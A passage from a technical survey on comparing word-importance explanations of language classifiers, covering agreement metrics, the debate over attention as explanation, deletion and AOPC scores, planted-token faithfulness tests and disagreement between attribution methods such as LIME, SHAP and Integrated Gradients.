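| Kendall's tau | −0.43 | 0 | the same order in as many pairs as possible | sizes of scores; whether a swap is at the top or in the tail |
| Spearman's rho | −0.25 | 0 | no word moving far | the same as tau |
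| Pearson's r | 0.99 | 0 | large scores on the same words | the order of the small scores when one word dominates |
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0.14 | the same top word | everything below it |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0.20 | 0.30 | the same set of top words | order within the set; near misses just outside it |
| Top-3 Kendall distance, penalty 1/2 (0 is best, 12 worst) | 5 | 6.2 | the same top words in the same order | sizes of scores; everything below third place |
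| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 | agreement on the first two or three words | most of the ranking |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.75 | agreement further down a long list | nearly everything in a short sentence |
| Rank agreement, k = 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 | top words in identical positions | words that move by a single place |
| Sign agreement, k = 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 if all scores are positive | top words that push the output the same way | order within the set |
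| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.29 | 0.50 | the same as tau, on a different scale | the same as tau |
| Agreement@3, two rankings | 0.60 | 0.65 | the same as Jaccard, on a scale that starts at 0.5 | the same as Jaccard |

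## Attention heat maps and deletion tests: what looks important and what changes the output

Agreement measures don't test whether the importance scores are accurate. If the scores don't reflect what changes a model's output, two models can have very similar scores without relying on the same words. Researchers have debated this problem mainly for attention weights, which many papers had shown as heat maps to explain why a model gave its answer.

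### The case against attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) discusses a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". A heat map of the classifier's attention highlights "waste", which seems to explain the verdict. Jain and Wallace then found different attention weights that highlight "was" instead. The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set of weights.

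Most of their models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text forwards and backwards and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer gives the vectors weights that add up to 1, and a final layer classifies the weighted average. The tasks included sentiment, news topics, medical records and question answering.

Their first test used Kendall's tau to compare attention with two other importance scores, gradients and leave-one-out deletion. On IMDB film reviews, attention's tau averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. On every task but one, gradients and deletion agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

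Jain and Wallace concede that the many irrelevant words in a text may add noise to tau. They reply that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, and the results for a simpler network that processes each word separately. In that network, tau between attention and gradients on IMDB was about 0.65. This is a good reply, but they acknowledge that it leaves open whether attention agrees with the other scores on just the top few words.

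In the second test, they shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times. The output often hardly changed, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69.

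The structure of the model makes this less mysterious. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on word $t$ and $s_t$ is the logit that the final layer would compute from that word's vector alone, the output is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability. The sum is a weighted average, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest $s_t$. Suppose every $s_t$ in the review is between −4.7 and −4.5. Then any attention weights whatsoever give a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. The vectors can be this similar because a BiLSTM carries information along the text, so the vector at "was" may already reflect the word "waste".

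One exception that fits this account is medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where shuffling the attention changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few telltale words in these records carry nearly all the evidence.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors it weights, not the words behind them. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted class changed. Some of their models combine words into sentence vectors and then weight the sentences, usually ten or fewer. In one such type of model, the predicted class stayed the same in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, whether they removed the top-weighted sentence or a random one. In another 8% to 12%, only removing the top-weighted sentence changed it. Attention was therefore better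 than chance at finding influential sentences, but usually no single sentence was decisive.

Another test removed vectors in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. Ranking by gradients usually required fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every model that mixed information between words, gradients required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

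### The reply, and a complaint about the experiments

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the invented attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so a great many sets of weights give the same weighted average. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

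"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention by training models with equal weights on every word. On the news topics, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 for a perfect classifier) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling attention weights doesn't test attention if the model hardly needs them, so the paper dropped the two news datasets. On the diabetes records, F1 fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

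Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained whole models to imitate the original's outputs while producing different attention. This worked, though it was harder than making up attention weights for each text separately. One such model for IMDB had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and its probabilities differed from the original's by 0.022 on average. The divergence between the two models' attention averaged 0.615, which is close to the maximum. So two models can give nearly the same outputs on the test texts while their heat maps have little in common. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained specifically for this result, so it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such pairs.

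Their last test asked whether the original attention was at least more useful. They took the attention weights from each model and used them, frozen, in a simple network that looks at every word in isolation. The F1 scores were:

| Weights given to the simple network | IMDB | Short film snippets | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
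| From the original BiLSTM | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights were far more useful than the imitator's, except on the anaemia records. Wiegreffe and Pinter fairly conclude that attention had learned something meaningful about the words. But the test shows which words are informative on their own, and the BiLSTM may have used them differently. The imitator still classified reviews well with its own weights, presumably because its vector for each word held information from elsewhere in the text.

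Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that attention weights can't give causal explanations. They use philosopher of science James Woodward's account of causation, in which an experimenter shows that one thing causes another by changing the first and seeing the second change. The intervention has to be "surgical", meaning that the other variables that could affect the outcome stay fixed. They say nobody can intervene on attention in this way, because it depends on everything the earlier layers compute.

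An experimenter can overwrite a neural network's attention weights while holding every word vector fixed, as Jain and Wallace did. This tests only the effect of the weights, but someone who sees "waste" highlighted in a review's heat map wants to know what would happen if the review didn't contain that word. Deleting the word would change the other words' vectors as well as the attention weights, so an experiment on the weights alone can't show what deleting it would do, whatever the result.

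### What later work found

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) tested the explanation based on similar vectors by modifying LSTMs to make their vectors less similar. Shuffling the attention in these modified models changed the output substantially, while shuffling it in an ordinary LSTM made little difference on several datasets. How well attention explains an output therefore depends on the model, which complicates comparing two models by their attention.

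In transformers, each attention weight multiplies a "value" vector computed from the token's representation, so a token's contribution depends on the size of that vector as well as the weight. *C²DLM* (2025) notes that punctuation and prepositions can attract disproportionate attention despite having unusually small value vectors. For example, a comma with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06. A noun with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.2, over three times as long, but a heat map of the weights would show the comma as more important.

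In one of the more thorough recent tests, *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that transcribe and translate recorded speech into text. One part of the model, the encoder, computes vectors from the audio. A second part writes the text, drawing on these vectors through weights called cross-attention. Developers use these weights to work out when a speaker said each word.

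Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention with a saliency map of the audio, which they made by masking random parts of the recording 20,000 times and measuring how much the model's probabilities for each output token changed. For a model that transcribes English, the Pearson correlation between individual attention heads and the map ranged from about −0.02 to 0.52. Averaging the last layer's heads gave a correlation of 0.59. Across models, languages and tasks, the best correlations were between 0.49 and 0.64.

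Papi and colleagues then masked the encoder's vectors instead of the audio. Correlations with this second map were higher, at 0.52 to 0.75, which suggests that mixing inside the encoder accounts for part of the mismatch but not all of it. Some of the agreement may be trivial, because both maps have to follow the order in which the speaker said the words, and the researchers computed each correlation over all words and moments of a recording together.

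They summarize their results as cross-attention capturing about half of the input's relevance. This treats a correlation of 0.5 as half, but shared variation is usually measured by squaring the correlation, which would give 24% to 41% for the audio and 27% to 57% for the encoder's vectors.

They also deleted the most important moments of the audio step by step and measured how fast the transcription got worse. On their scale, where higher is better, cross-attention scored 41.2 and the saliency map scored 91.3. But the saliency map also picks out sound frequencies, which cross-attention does not cover. When they reduced the map to time alone, it scored 52.9. Even this comparison favours the map somewhat, because both the map and the test set parts of the audio to zero.

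For text generators, *RIFT* (2026) compared attention-based scores with the effect of replacing tokens, on 576 prompts and four models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. One of the scores was attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside rollout. It treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Two such models would therefore have a Kendall's tau of 1 on almost any text, regardless of which tokens mattered.

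But the attention weights do contain information about causal influence. *RIFT*'s own method treats them as electrical conductances and looks for the path of least resistance from each token to the answer. It beat rollout, attention flow and simple distance from the answer in every planned comparison, by 0.23 to 0.88 in average Spearman correlation with the measured effects of replacing tokens. Replacing the same token with two different random tokens produces different effects, so even a perfect method couldn't reach a correlation of 1. *RIFT* achieved 77% to 96% of the agreement between two such replacements. Analysts who want to use attention would benefit from running a similar check on the models they're studying.

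### When two words say the same thing

All of these studies judge attention against deletion, replacement or gradients, so their conclusions depend on whether those methods are reliable. For example, four simple models could classify the review "A superb film with a wonderful cast" as positive (1) or not (0). Model A outputs 1 if the review contains "superb", model B if it contains "wonderful", model C if it contains either word, and model D only if it contains both. All four classify this review as positive.

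| Model | Full review | Without "superb" | Without "wonderful" | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "superb" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: "wonderful" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: either word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: both words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model C is the redundant kind of model, for which leave-one-out gives both words 0 and Shapley values give each word ½. A model that called every text positive would also have leave-one-out scores of 0. D's Shapley values are ½ each as well, because whichever word comes second adds 1. The full set of scores, with "superb" first in each pair, is:

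| Model | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| C | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| D | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

The other five words of the review score zero throughout. Kendall's tau-b, the version that corrects for ties, then gives these results:

| Models compared | Tau-b, leave-one-out | Tau-b, Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| A and C | undefined | 0.65 |
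| A and D | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C and D | undefined | 1 |

Leave-one-out scores can't be used to compare C with any model, even an identical copy. In a trained network the scores would seldom be exactly zero, so the program would return a correlation. That is worse in a way, because the correlation would depend largely on tiny differences. Deleting "superb" might lower the probability from 0.999 to 0.998 and deleting "cast" might lower it to 0.997, which would rank "cast" above "superb".

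Shapley values show that C uses both words, but they are the same for C and D, even though deleting "superb" has no effect on C and reverses D's prediction. Leave-one-out scores do distinguish C from D. However, two scores cannot hold all the information in the four outputs in each row of the first table. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a model like C in *Normalized AOPC*. The two words' scores would both have to be 0 to match the single deletions, but would have to add up to 1 to match the deletion of both words.

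An analyst can look for redundancy by deleting words in pairs. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, which is few enough to test on most models, but testing every larger combination usually takes too much compute.

### Why deletion isn't a clean causal test

Deletion tests intervene on the input, which attention heat maps don't, but they change more than the presence of one word. If we delete "moving" from "wonderfully acted and very moving", the text ends in "and very". The output may change because a sign of praise is gone, or because few sentences in the model's training data break off like this. Edin and colleagues list this ambiguity as one of the main criticisms of deletion tests. They add that the problem is whether the shortened text is unlike the model's training data, not whether it looks odd to people.

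Many researchers therefore replace the word instead of deleting it, which keeps the length or the tokenization stable, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains. But no replacement is neutral. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces token embeddings with vectors of zeros. Edin and colleagues use BERT's mask token, which marks a missing word in pretraining. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they use its end-of-text token instead. A difference between BERT and GPT-2 in such a test could therefore come partly from the different replacement tokens.

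This effect can be considerable. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran LIME on a BERT classifier whose two decisive words they knew. On average, LIME ranked 88% of the decisive words in its top two when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, and 62% when it used the mask token. The researchers suspect this is because BERT sees the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token. Erasing words was worse, on average, than either replacement.

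Replacing a word with another ordinary word keeps the text more natural, but the result depends on the word chosen. Replacing "superb" with "good" measures the difference between strong and mild praise, while replacing it with "dreadful" measures the difference between praise and criticism. Averaging over many replacements helps if the analyst uses the same ones for every model.

### Comparing deletion scores between models

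Researchers also use deletion to grade importance rankings. They remove the words from the top of a ranking downwards, and a faithful ranking should make the output fall quickly. The usual score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_N$ are the words in order of removal,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r_1,\dots,r_i)\big]$$

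It is tempting to conclude that the model with the higher AOPC is the one whose ranking is more accurate. Edin and colleagues show why this is wrong with two linear models that read four features, each present or absent:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both functions output 1 when all four features are present, and their coefficients are the exact importance scores. Removing the features of $f_1$ in order of importance, starting with the most important, lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, so the AOPC, which is the average of these drops, is 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, so the AOPC is 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, but $f_2$ scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature.

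Redundancy also lowers the score. For the seven-word review above, removing "superb" first gives model A an AOPC of 1. For model C, no removal order can score above 6/7, because the first removal never has an effect.

The best achievable AOPC differs widely between real models. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removing words from Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. They found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared such scores between models.

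Their remedy is to rescale the score by the lowest and highest values that any order can reach for that model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both linear models now score 1. Trying every order is impossible for longer texts, so the search keeps only the most promising orders at each step. This took about ten minutes for BERT on a 512-token text. Keeping five orders at a time was usually enough, but models trained on a set of news articles required 1,000.

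Rescaling often changed how the models ranked. On the news articles, the model rankings before and after rescaling had a Kendall's tau of only 0.25, but on long IMDB reviews it was 0.93. The ranking of attribution methods within one model changed much less, with a tau of at least 0.81 on every dataset. Edin and colleagues therefore consider the plain score good enough for choosing a method for a single model, but not for comparing models, even ones that differ only in their random seed.

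Some gaps between models remained after rescaling. For longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. The word ranking for RoBERTa would therefore be much less accurate than the one for BERT. Low agreement between the two rankings could come from the poor explanation of RoBERTa, even if both models relied on the same words.

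The rescaled score is still a deletion score, so unnatural texts and the choice of replacement affect it too. In some other variants, a word's importance score sets the probability of keeping it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the text. That method's explanations can look more faithful just because the model receives more of the text.

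### Tests where the cause is known

A better way to judge importance scores is to build a model whose decisive words are known in advance. Sarpong and Commey observe that people's highlighting of a text can't show whether the scores are right, because the model may rely on other words.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data and inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts. In the simplest version, one token sets the label to 0 and another sets it to 1, regardless of the rest of the text. In a harder version, both tokens are present and their order determines the label. They trained a BERT model and an LSTM on a mix of these texts and the original data.

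They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts containing the planted tokens, every model reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens alone must therefore have decided the label, so a faithful importance ranking should put them at the top.

The table shows the average share of planted tokens that ranked first (when one token was planted) or in the top two (when a pair was planted) in short film-review sentences.

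| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Both models relied on the same ordered pair of tokens, but the gradient norm identified the pair nearly perfectly for BERT and found only about half of it for the LSTM. Input times gradient did well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. Using the same method for both models therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. If the gradient norm ranks both tokens at the top for BERT but only one of them for the LSTM, the top-2 Jaccard similarity is 1/3, and the models appear to disagree.

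Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The planted tokens are also unusually easy to find, since they completely determine the label and have no synonyms elsewhere in the text. A method that misses them is hard to trust, but even a successful method might fail on a review that praises a film in five different ways.

Newer tests are designed to stay closer to ordinary text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests importance scores for features inside a language model, but its method would work for words too. When importance scores don't correlate with measured effects, either the scores are wrong or the experiment cannot detect correct ones. To tell which, the study takes sentences with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and deletes that word,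 so the direction in which the output should move is known beforehand. It excludes sentences with two such words because the second would still express the sentiment after the first was deleted, as in model C.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) plants a known mechanism in the network rather than in the text. It adds units to GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. These units stay at exactly zero on every ordinary test prompt, so they don't affect the models' normal answers. It then intervenes on the models' internal activations, once with the added units switched on and once with them off. If the results differ, the intervention has activated a pathway the model wasn't using, and some of the measured effect comes from the experiment itself.

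## One model, several explanation methods

Suppose an analyst ranks the words in a text by importance, using LIME for one classifier and Integrated Gradients for another, and the two rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.1. The low agreement could come from the models or from the methods. To find out, the analyst can apply both methods to one model. The weights and text are then the same, so any disagreement comes from the methods, including the random sampling that some of them use.

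### Six methods on two networks

Neely and colleagues ran this test on DistilBERT and on a BiLSTM of the kind Jain and Wallace used. They compared attention with five attribution methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They used attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for the BiLSTM. DeepLIFT scores words by how the network's activations differ from those on a reference input. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and both approximate Shapley values.

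Two of the five datasets contain film reviews: single sentences in SST-2 and longer texts in IMDb. The other three contain sentence pairs. In MNLI and SNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, and in Quora it judges whether two questions are duplicates. Neely and colleagues trained each model from three random seeds, explained 500 test examples per dataset for each copy, and averaged tau over all of them. These are some of the results:

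| Methods compared | DistilBERT, IMDb | BiLSTM, IMDb | DistilBERT, Quora | BiLSTM, Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.105 | 0.654 | 0.141 | 0.210 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.070 | 0.585 | 0.003 | 0.190 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.252 | 0.249 | 0.227 | 0.089 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.109 | 0.702 | 0.054 | 0.243 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.550 | 0.941 | 0.467 | 0.742 |

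LIME and Integrated Gradients give word rankings with a tau of about 0.1 even when both explain the same DistilBERT model. An analyst who used LIME on one model and Integrated Gradients on another therefore couldn't conclude anything about the models from a tau of about 0.1.

Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP agreed much better, with a tau between 0.39 and 0.55 on DistilBERT across the five datasets, which is unsurprising because one uses the other's computation. The low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is more worrying because both are supposed to approximate Shapley values. At least one must approximate them poorly, unless the two methods disagree mainly about words that hardly matter.

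Some of LIME's disagreement could be sampling noise, since it used 1,000 altered versions of each review to estimate scores for up to 240 tokens. But with the same settings, LIME and Integrated Gradients had a tau of 0.654 on the BiLSTM, so the number of samples can't be the whole explanation.

The results also weaken Jain and Wallace's argument that other methods agree better with one another than with attention. The BiLSTM results on IMDb do show this pattern, with a tau of 0.20 to 0.25 between attention and the five other methods and at least 0.56 among those methods. The pattern disappears in DistilBERT, where attention agreed better with DeepLIFT than LIME did on all five datasets. Rejecting attention for its low agreement with DeepLIFT would therefore mean rejecting LIME as well.

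### Two examples with a tau near zero

Neely and colleagues show heat maps from all six methods for one SST-2 sentence. The maps look roughly alike, and every method except Integrated Gradients highlights the word "technically", but the average tau is only 0.01.

The second example is the MNLI pair "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help". Here the methods highlight different words, yet the average tau is 0.05, slightly higher than for the maps that look alike. A reader could not tell from the two tau values which example had the shared top word, but top-1 overlap would have distinguished them.

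The choice of tau doesn't fully explain the low averages. Neely and colleagues obtained similar results with Spearman's and Pearson's correlations. When Jukić and colleagues repeated the DistilBERT experiment with four of the methods, Pearson's r averaged 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the dataset. That is about twice the value of tau, but still low for explanations of the same decisions.

### Agreement as evidence of faithfulness

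Several researchers have used agreement to judge explanation methods. If a new way of computing attention correlates better with Integrated Gradients, they take this as evidence that it is more faithful. Neely and colleagues call the practice "agreement as evaluation" and want researchers to stop using it to evaluate attention.

They argue that there is no accepted standard to agree with. LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT rank DistilBERT's words so differently that attention couldn't match all three, and nobody has established which one it should match. Tau can also be close to zero even when two methods pick out the same word, as in the "technically" example. The practice also rests on the assumption that there is one ideal ranking. If two words contradict each other across a pair of sentences, it isn't clear which should rank first, and several rankings may describe the model equally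 well.

They suggest trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task. This would replace agreement with plausibility, which can favor wrong explanations. For the newsgroup classifier that relies on "Posting", people would reject an explanation that correctly highlighted that word and accept a wrong one that fit their intuition.

Jukić and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a trained model can have only one importance ranking for each decision, so when two methods disagree, at least one of them is unfaithful.

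This follows only if both methods measure the same thing. Deletion and Shapley values give different scores for the model that accepts either "superb" or "wonderful", and both are correct because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers. The premise that both methods measure the same thing is much more convincing for Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are meant to estimate the same quantity.

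Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. In the planted-token tests of Bastings and colleagues, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients both usually missed the token that decided BERT's prediction. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that using agreement as a test assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify. They still think agreement adds some credibility alongside other tests.

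### Raising agreement by changing the model

Jukić and colleagues suspected that methods disagree because the network mixes the words together so thoroughly that tracing an output back to single words becomes difficult. They tested this by adding a penalty during training. One penalty, called tying, is the average squared distance between each word's vector $h_i$ inside the network and its original embedding $e_i$:

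$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i-e_i\rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The other, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text, so that training pushes the vectors to point in different directions.

They averaged tau over all pairs of four methods (DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and their two SHAP variants) and over five training runs:

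| Dataset | BiLSTM | with conicity | with tying | DistilBERT | with conicity | with tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective film snippets | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| SST-2 sentences | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Types of question | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Tying raised agreement for both networks on every dataset, while conicity had mixed effects. F1 fell by at most 0.03. The BiLSTM averages are somewhat high because DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP gave identical rankings in the version without a penalty. Without that pair, the average for film snippets drops from 0.52 to 0.42.

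These results support the idea that mixing causes disagreement. They don't show which method was right about the original model, because training with the penalty produces a different model, which may just be easier to explain.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. I think this is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof of faithfulness, since a model may show high agreement because it was trained to.

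Jukić and colleagues also found that methods agreed least on texts that were easy to learn. They called a text easy if the model classified it correctly after each of the five passes through the training data, and ambiguous if it did so after only two or three of them. On SST-2, Pearson's r averaged 0.24 for easy texts and 0.36 for ambiguous ones. The order was the same on the other three datasets.

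Their explanation is that an easy text contains plenty of evidence for the right label, so small changes barely affect the output and gradient-based methods have little to measure. An ambiguous text is close to the point where the model's predicted label changes, so each word makes more difference. If this is right, comparing two models only on texts that both classify confidently would select the texts with the least reliable explanations.

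### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement on an LSTM that sorts news texts into four topics. They applied six methods to 7,600 test texts: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. The plain gradient and gradient times input did share 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

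LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.27, and Kernel SHAP's averaged 0.11. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 with each other on photographs when the features were large regions of the image. Agreement between two methods on images is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on text. Krishna and colleagues compared two tabular datasets and suggest that disagreement grows with the number of features. A news text has dozens of words, each of which is a feature.

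In interviews with 25 data scientists, 22 said they almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 said they had run into disagreements between methods. To examine how people respond to such disagreements, a second study showed 25 participants five pairs of conflicting explanations each, for a network that predicts a defendant's risk of reoffending from seven features. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7% of the time.

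About a third of the reasons concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements in their own work, but this figure is based on only the 14 people who said they had met such disagreements there. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear approach, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much.

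### Preferences for words and positions

Explanation methods may disagree because they have different biases, such as giving too much importance to words at the start of a text. This is hard to check on real reviews, because the first word might really matter. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, therefore created texts in which no word or position should matter.

In one dataset, each text is a random sequence of 20 commas and periods with a random label. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, on 8,000 such texts from ten random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new texts. The researchers then recorded which token each of six methods ranked first in 1,000 test texts. With no bias, the top token would fall on each of the 20 positions equally often. They measured the departure from this even spread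 by Jensen-Shannon distance, which here runs from 0 (no bias) to 1.

The plain gradient scored 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first position. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.11 and 0.16, but on ModernBERT it favoured periods over commas. LIME scored 0.23 on BERT and 0.07 on ModernBERT.

A shared bias like this can make two models look alike. Suppose a method ranks the first of 20 tokens highest in half of all texts and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random. If it does this independently for two models, they will have the same top token in 26% of texts. If it picked evenly among all 20 tokens, they would match in only 5%.

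The bias depends on the model as well as the method. In a second dataset, where each text was a shuffled set of different punctuation marks, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.44 on BERT and 0.05 on ModernBERT. Its bias toward particular marks was instead lower on BERT, at 0.34, than on ModernBERT, at 0.56. Using the same method for both models would therefore not cancel out the bias.

The explanation method may not cause all of this. A network trained on random labels may still react more to its first token, in which case a large gradient there would be accurate. But the six methods gave different patterns for the same trained networks, so the network can't be the only cause. It's also unclear how far the results carry over to models that have learned something, because when the output hardly depends on the input, the top token may just have the largest of 20 tiny scores.

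Kamp and colleagues addressed this with a real task, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Each test text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six sentence orders. A method that follows the strongest sentence should place its top word in the first, second and third sentences equally often. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98, and the position biases were mostly small. BERT's explanations favoured the last sentence slightly, especially in non-causal texts. On causal texts, ModernBERT's bias ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP. Part of the improvement may come from counting three sentences instead of 20 positions, but a clear signal in the text probably also helps.

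They also asked whether a method that disagrees with all the others is more likely to be wrong. In the artificial data, the method furthest from the others was also the most biased towards certain positions in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the most biased towards certain tokens in four of the six. This gives some support to using agreement as evaluation, though less than it seems. If five methods spread their choices fairly evenly and one doesn't, that one will be furthest both from the even spread and from the other five. The result would look different if most methods shared a bias.

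### Interactions between words

Methods can also disagree without any of them being biased, because the effect of one word can depend on other words. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) divides the input features into groups and proves that interactions between the groups cause the disagreements between explanation methods and between measures of faithfulness. Without these interactions, one explanation is best by every such measure.

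The model that needs either "superb" or "wonderful" shows how this works. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. The model computes

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

Each word contributes 1 by itself, and the last term, the interaction, takes 1 away when both are present. The model that needs both words is just the interaction, $f = x_1x_2$. For a review with both words, the methods give each word these scores:

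| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Add the word to an empty text | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated Gradients, from an empty text | ½ | ½ |
| Delete the word from the full text | 0 | 1 |

Adding a word to an empty text leaves out the interaction. Deletion counts all of it toward each word's score, and the other two methods give each word half. In a model without the interaction, $f = x_1 + x_2$, all four methods would give each word a score of 1.

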